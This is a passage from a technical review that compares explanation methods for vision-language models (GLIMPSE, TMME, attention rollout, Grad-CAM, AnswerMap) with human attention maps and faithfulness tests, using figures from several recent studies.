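The size of the language model did not significantly affect the focus, even between versions of LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, but the part of the model that processes the image did. In the small captioning models described earlier, the type of text generator affected agreement with gaze far more than the type of image network. That comparison varied the type of text generator rather than its size, and the studies also made their maps differently. Attention weights in the text generator should be sensitive to its design, while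 a mask over the photograph changes the image before the model processes it.

### One model, six maps

Shen returns to attention weights in GLIMPSE but combines them with gradients. The method makes a map for each token and then merges the maps.

1. For every attention weight, it calculates the gradient of the token's score, which measures how much a slightly higher weight would raise that score.
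2. It multiplies each weight by its gradient and sets negative results to zero. A weight of 0.3 with a gradient of 2 counts as 0.6, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −1 counts as 0.
3. It combines the heads in each layer, giving more say to heads that concentrate their attention where the gradients are positive.
4. It passes these values through the layers, adding each layer's contribution to a running total. This captures indirect influence, as when an image patch affects a word of the question that then affects the answer. Later layers count for more, as do layers with larger gradients.
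5. It averages the maps for all the tokens, giving more weight to tokens that the model was confident about and that relate closely to the question.

Shen applied GLIMPSE and several older methods to one model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, and compared the maps with VQA-HAT. Attention rollout traces how information flows by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. TMME, on which GLIMPSE builds, also multiplies weights by their positive gradients, but treats all heads and layers alike. Shen tested TMME with all layers and with only the last 12.

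| Method | Rank correlation | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, averaged over layers | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | −0.082 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.267 |
| TMME, all layers | −0.153 | −0.205 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.591 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 1.014 |

Every row uses the same model, answers and human maps, yet the rank correlation ranges from −0.153 to 0.250. By comparison, the correlations for the four attention maps from 2016 differ by at most 0.018. Someone who used TMME with all layers would conclude that Qwen2.5-VL tends to rank the parts of an image in the opposite order from people, while someone who used only the last 12 layers would conclude that it tends to rank them in the same order.

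GLIMPSE's score fell from 0.250 to −0.167 when Shen removed the extra weight that the method gives to later layers. Shen attributes this to noise from the early layers, but random noise would bring the score to about zero. TMME's score with all layers is about 14 standard errors below zero, so the early layers must systematically favour parts of the image that people ignore. Attention sinks in the background would have this effect.

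The results for raw attention also depend heavily on the measure. Its rank correlation is barely distinguishable from zero, but its NSS of 0.485 means that its values are about half a standard deviation above average at the places people used most. Raw attention evidently captures some of the main evidence, but its ranking of the rest of the image is almost unrelated to people's.

GLIMPSE's score is the highest of the six but still low. Das and colleagues got between 0.246 and 0.264 from the plain attention weights of their 2016 models, and 0.458 from a central spot that used neither the photograph nor the question. Shen's averaged human maps should be easier to match than the single maps in VQA-HAT. Shen reports no score for a central spot. Shen's results are also for the best-performing settings, so tuning may account for part of GLIMPSE's lead.

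### Deletion and insertion tests

A method might produce human-like maps that appeal to people but don't reflect the model. Shen used deletion and insertion tests to check for this. The deletion test blurs image patches in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and tracks the probability the model assigns to its original answer. If the map is faithful, this probability should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a fully blurred image and restores patches in the same order, so the probability should recover quickly if the map is faithful.

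Shen rescales confidence so that it is 1 for the original image and 0 for the fully blurred one, then averages it over the first 5%, 15% or 30% of patches. Low scores are better for deletion and high scores for insertion. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) explains why researchers concentrate on small changes like these. Once a large part of the image is removed, it no longer resembles anything the model was trained on, and the model's confidence may have little further to fall.

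Shen also ranked the patches by the human maps, as if these were explanations of the model:

| Order of the patches | Deletion, first 5% | Deletion, first 30% | Insertion, first 5% | Insertion, first 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.904 | 0.723 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | 0.975 | 0.901 | −0.089 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.782 | 0.027 | 0.251 |
| TMME, all layers | 0.979 | 0.896 | 0.078 | 0.194 |
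| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.937 | 0.719 | −0.005 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | 0.852 | 0.589 | 0.149 | 0.502 |

The human maps did better than every method on both tests. Their lead over GLIMPSE is negligible for the first 5% of patches and larger after that. As the restored share of the image rose from 15% to 30%, confidence averaged 0.66 with the human order, 0.57 with GLIMPSE's and 0.38 with raw attention's, as calculated from the 15% and 30% averages.

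Among the six methods, those whose maps agree more with human attention maps also do better on these tests. The rank correlation between agreement and the insertion score for the first 30% is 0.94, but six methods on one model is a small sample.

### Why the human maps did so well

One possible interpretation is that the model depends on much the same regions as people do, but the usual explanation methods don't reveal this. If so, attention weights agree poorly with human attention maps largely because they are a poor measure of which regions the model depends on.

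Another possible explanation is that maps with connected areas score better on these tests. A single sharp patch in a blurred photograph shows very little, while 20 adjacent patches may show a whole dog. Human maps consist of connected areas on prominent objects, often near the middle, so they may restore more information than a scattered map that ranks individual patches just as accurately. The human maps Shen used are also averaged over at least three people, which makes them even smoother.

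VQA-HAT has a more specific advantage in the insertion test, which repeats the dataset's collection procedure with a model as the viewer. Workers who knew the correct answer started with a blurred photograph and sharpened the regions another viewer would need to answer the question. Good results show that regions sufficient for people are often sufficient for the model too, but they don't show that the model relies on those regions when it can see the whole photograph.

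Work on other tasks somewhat supports the first reading. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared human gaze with maps from models that detect vehicles in driving scenes. The human maps were generally more faithful than the gradient-based maps when measured by deletion and insertion. The scenes often contained several vehicles, so one central blob would not have been enough.

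Liu and colleagues then trained an explanation method to make its maps resemble human attention. For vehicle detection, the maps became both more human-like and more faithful. For image classification, where a photograph usually shows one main object, they became more human-like but less faithful. This suggests that the faithfulness tests do not simply give higher scores to compact, human-like maps, because such maps should then have done best on classification.

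Using a central blob and the human map for another question about the same photograph as controls would help to separate the two readings for VQA. If the other question's map did nearly as well as the correct human map, most of the advantage would come from prominent objects and not from the evidence for the particular question. Shen reports neither control, so for now it seems that both readings are probably true in part.

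A human map stays the same whichever model answers and whatever the answer is, so even a perfect score would not make it a faithful explanation in general. The human maps' good results are therefore better evidence of the other methods' weakness than of the human maps' faithfulness.

The tests can mislead when a model does not need the image. According to Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, vision-language models can often answer from the text alone. Changing only the image then has little effect on the answer, so a map that correctly shows what the model used can receive a poor score.

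### The dispute over the negative scores

Shen argues that large vision-language models are not intrinsically out of line with people and that researchers have viewed them "through the wrong lens". If Shen is right, the negative scores found by Xing and colleagues may come from an objective that rewards small, scattered regions over all of the evidence. GLIMPSE's score of 0.250 is 0.45 higher than the score Xing and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5.

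As Shen acknowledges, the two results come from different models, and the questions may also have come from different parts of VQA-HAT. Nobody has published the optimised masks for Qwen2.5-VL or the GLIMPSE maps for LLaVA-1.5 on the same questions, so it is unknown how much of this gap comes from the explanation method. Results on Qwen2.5-VL alone span a range of 0.40 across methods, so the choice of method could account for most of the gap.

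Shen is probably right that the masks' sparsity lowers agreement. The search penalises any extra area, so if a cat's head is enough to restore the answer "cat", the penalty favours leaving out the body, which a person might also sharpen. However, the calculation above showed that a small mask should usually score near zero, so sparsity is not a full explanation.

Higher agreement with human attention is also not evidence that GLIMPSE explains the model accurately. It would be circular to choose an explanation method because its maps look more human and then use it to show that models attend like people. Shen's deletion and insertion results are better evidence because they depend on the model's answers, but Shen left the optimised masks out of that comparison.

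Xing and colleagues also report good deletion and insertion scores. On one set of questions, their masks for LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.402 on deletion and 0.965 on insertion, compared with 0.651 and 0.587 for Grad-CAM. Their method had a built-in advantage because it searches for masks that do well on nearly the same quantities. Each paper's method scored best on that paper's tests, yet the two methods' agreement scores had opposite signs. A map evidently does not have to resemble a human one to do well on these tests.

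Agreement can also be low because the model and people use different evidence, as in the earlier clay tennis court example. In another of Shen's examples, the question is whether people in a boat are going forward or backward. The human map follows the body of the boat, while the model's covers the oars and the splash, and the model again answers correctly. In both examples, a person could defend the model's answer by pointing to the regions it used.

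### Comparing maps with the model's own answers

*AnswerMap* (2026) tests explanation methods without using human maps. Its own method divides the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows the model one band at a time, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. Each cell of the map gets the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. If the row's probability is 0.9, the cell scores 0.72 when the column's probability is 0.8, but only 0.09 when it is 0.1.

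This measures whether a region is sufficient by itself, so redundant evidence does not lower the region's value as it does with occlusion. However, if the object appears in two places, the band method also gives high values to the two empty cells where the rows and columns of those places cross.

In the first test, the model pointed at an object that matched a description, and the researchers checked whether each map ranked that point above a random one. In the second, they greyed out the top eighth of each map and counted how many correct answers changed. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-4B, and chance is 0.5 in the first column.

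| Map | Agreement with the model's own pointing (AUC) | Answers changed, text in photographs | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, eight bands each way | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| TMME | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random region | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

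On GQA, removing the regions with the most attention changed no more answers than removing random ones. Attention weights also fail to match the model's own pointing, so their low agreement with people is at least partly because they are poor explanations of the model. But the result varies by model. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the best attention layer scored 0.634 on the pointing test, well above chance.

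The ranking of methods also varies across papers. In most of these tests, TMME was the best of the methods that need access to the model's internals, but in Shen's comparison with people, TMME with all layers was the worst on Qwen2.5-VL. Xing and colleagues found that TMME did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion for LLaVA-1.5. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion in the deletion test was about 5 points on Qwen3-VL-4B but less than 1 point on each of the three other models.

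AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the researchers could also run it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, whose attention weights are not public. The paper does not compare AnswerMap's maps with the human maps in VQA-HAT. That comparison would show whether a method that does well on both of these tests also finds closer agreement between models and people.

### Gaze comparisons outside VQA

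*Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-Language Models* introduces a dataset for comparing where models and people attend when they answer the same questions. Two gaze studies from 2026 cover tasks other than VQA. They provide a general comparison of current models with people, but their scores do not measure how far the two agree on the evidence for an answer.

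In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues scored models separately against the gaze of people who described each photograph and of people who judged what someone in it was paying attention to. For models with several attention heads, they used the head that best matched human gaze on each task and checked that choice on held-out photographs. The best small captioning model computes only one map for each word, so they didn't have to choose a head. The table gives rank correlations with individual viewers and, in brackets, percentages of the human ceiling.

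| Map | Describing the scene | Judging a person's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Another viewer (human ceiling) | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 0.234 (94%) | 0.234 (86%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.163 (66%) | 0.207 (76%) |
| Best small captioning model | 0.222 (89%) | 0.241 (89%) |
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 0.233 (94%) | 0.203 (74%) |
| Outlines of all the people | 0.200 (80%) | 0.266 (98%) |

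The human ceilings are less than half the 0.623 in VQA-HAT, partly because they come from comparing single viewers on a fine grid. People describing a scene can also choose what to talk about, whereas VQA-HAT workers all had the same question and answer.

A low ceiling inflates the percentages. If each viewer's map were a shared pattern plus random noise, a map of the shared pattern would correlate with individual viewers' maps at about the square root of the ceiling, or 0.50 for describing and 0.52 for judging attention. Molmo's score, 94% of the ceiling, would then be just under half of the attainable correlation.

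Simple maps also come close to the ceiling. When people described the scene, the average gaze on the other photographs did as well as Molmo, although it contains no information about the photograph in question. Christian and colleagues controlled for this average by removing the part of each correlation it could explain. Molmo still reached 89% of the recalculated ceiling for describing, but Qwen3.5 fell to 32%. Two current models with moderately similar raw agreement can therefore differ greatly in how much of that agreement depends on the photograph.

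Zhang found that the search points Qwen3-VL named had an average Pearson correlation of 0.73 with the gaze of people searching for an object when it was present, and 0.45 when it was absent. When the object is present, the model's points and people's gaze both fall mostly on it, so the higher correlation largely reflects the model's ability to find the object.

People's gaze during search was biased towards the centre, unlike the models' search points. The order in which the models named places matched people's search barely better than a random order did. The models can identify likely places for a bottle without going through them as a person would.

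Zhang also made maps from the same models' attention weights, using layers chosen for their agreement with gaze on 54 other photographs. For Qwen3-VL, these maps scored 0.53 when the object was present and 0.21 when it was absent, well below the scores for the points it named. When Gemma 4 had to memorise the scenes without the object, its points scored 0.42 and its attention weights 0.13. Asking a model where it would look and reading its attention weights can therefore give quite different impressions of how closely it resembles a person.
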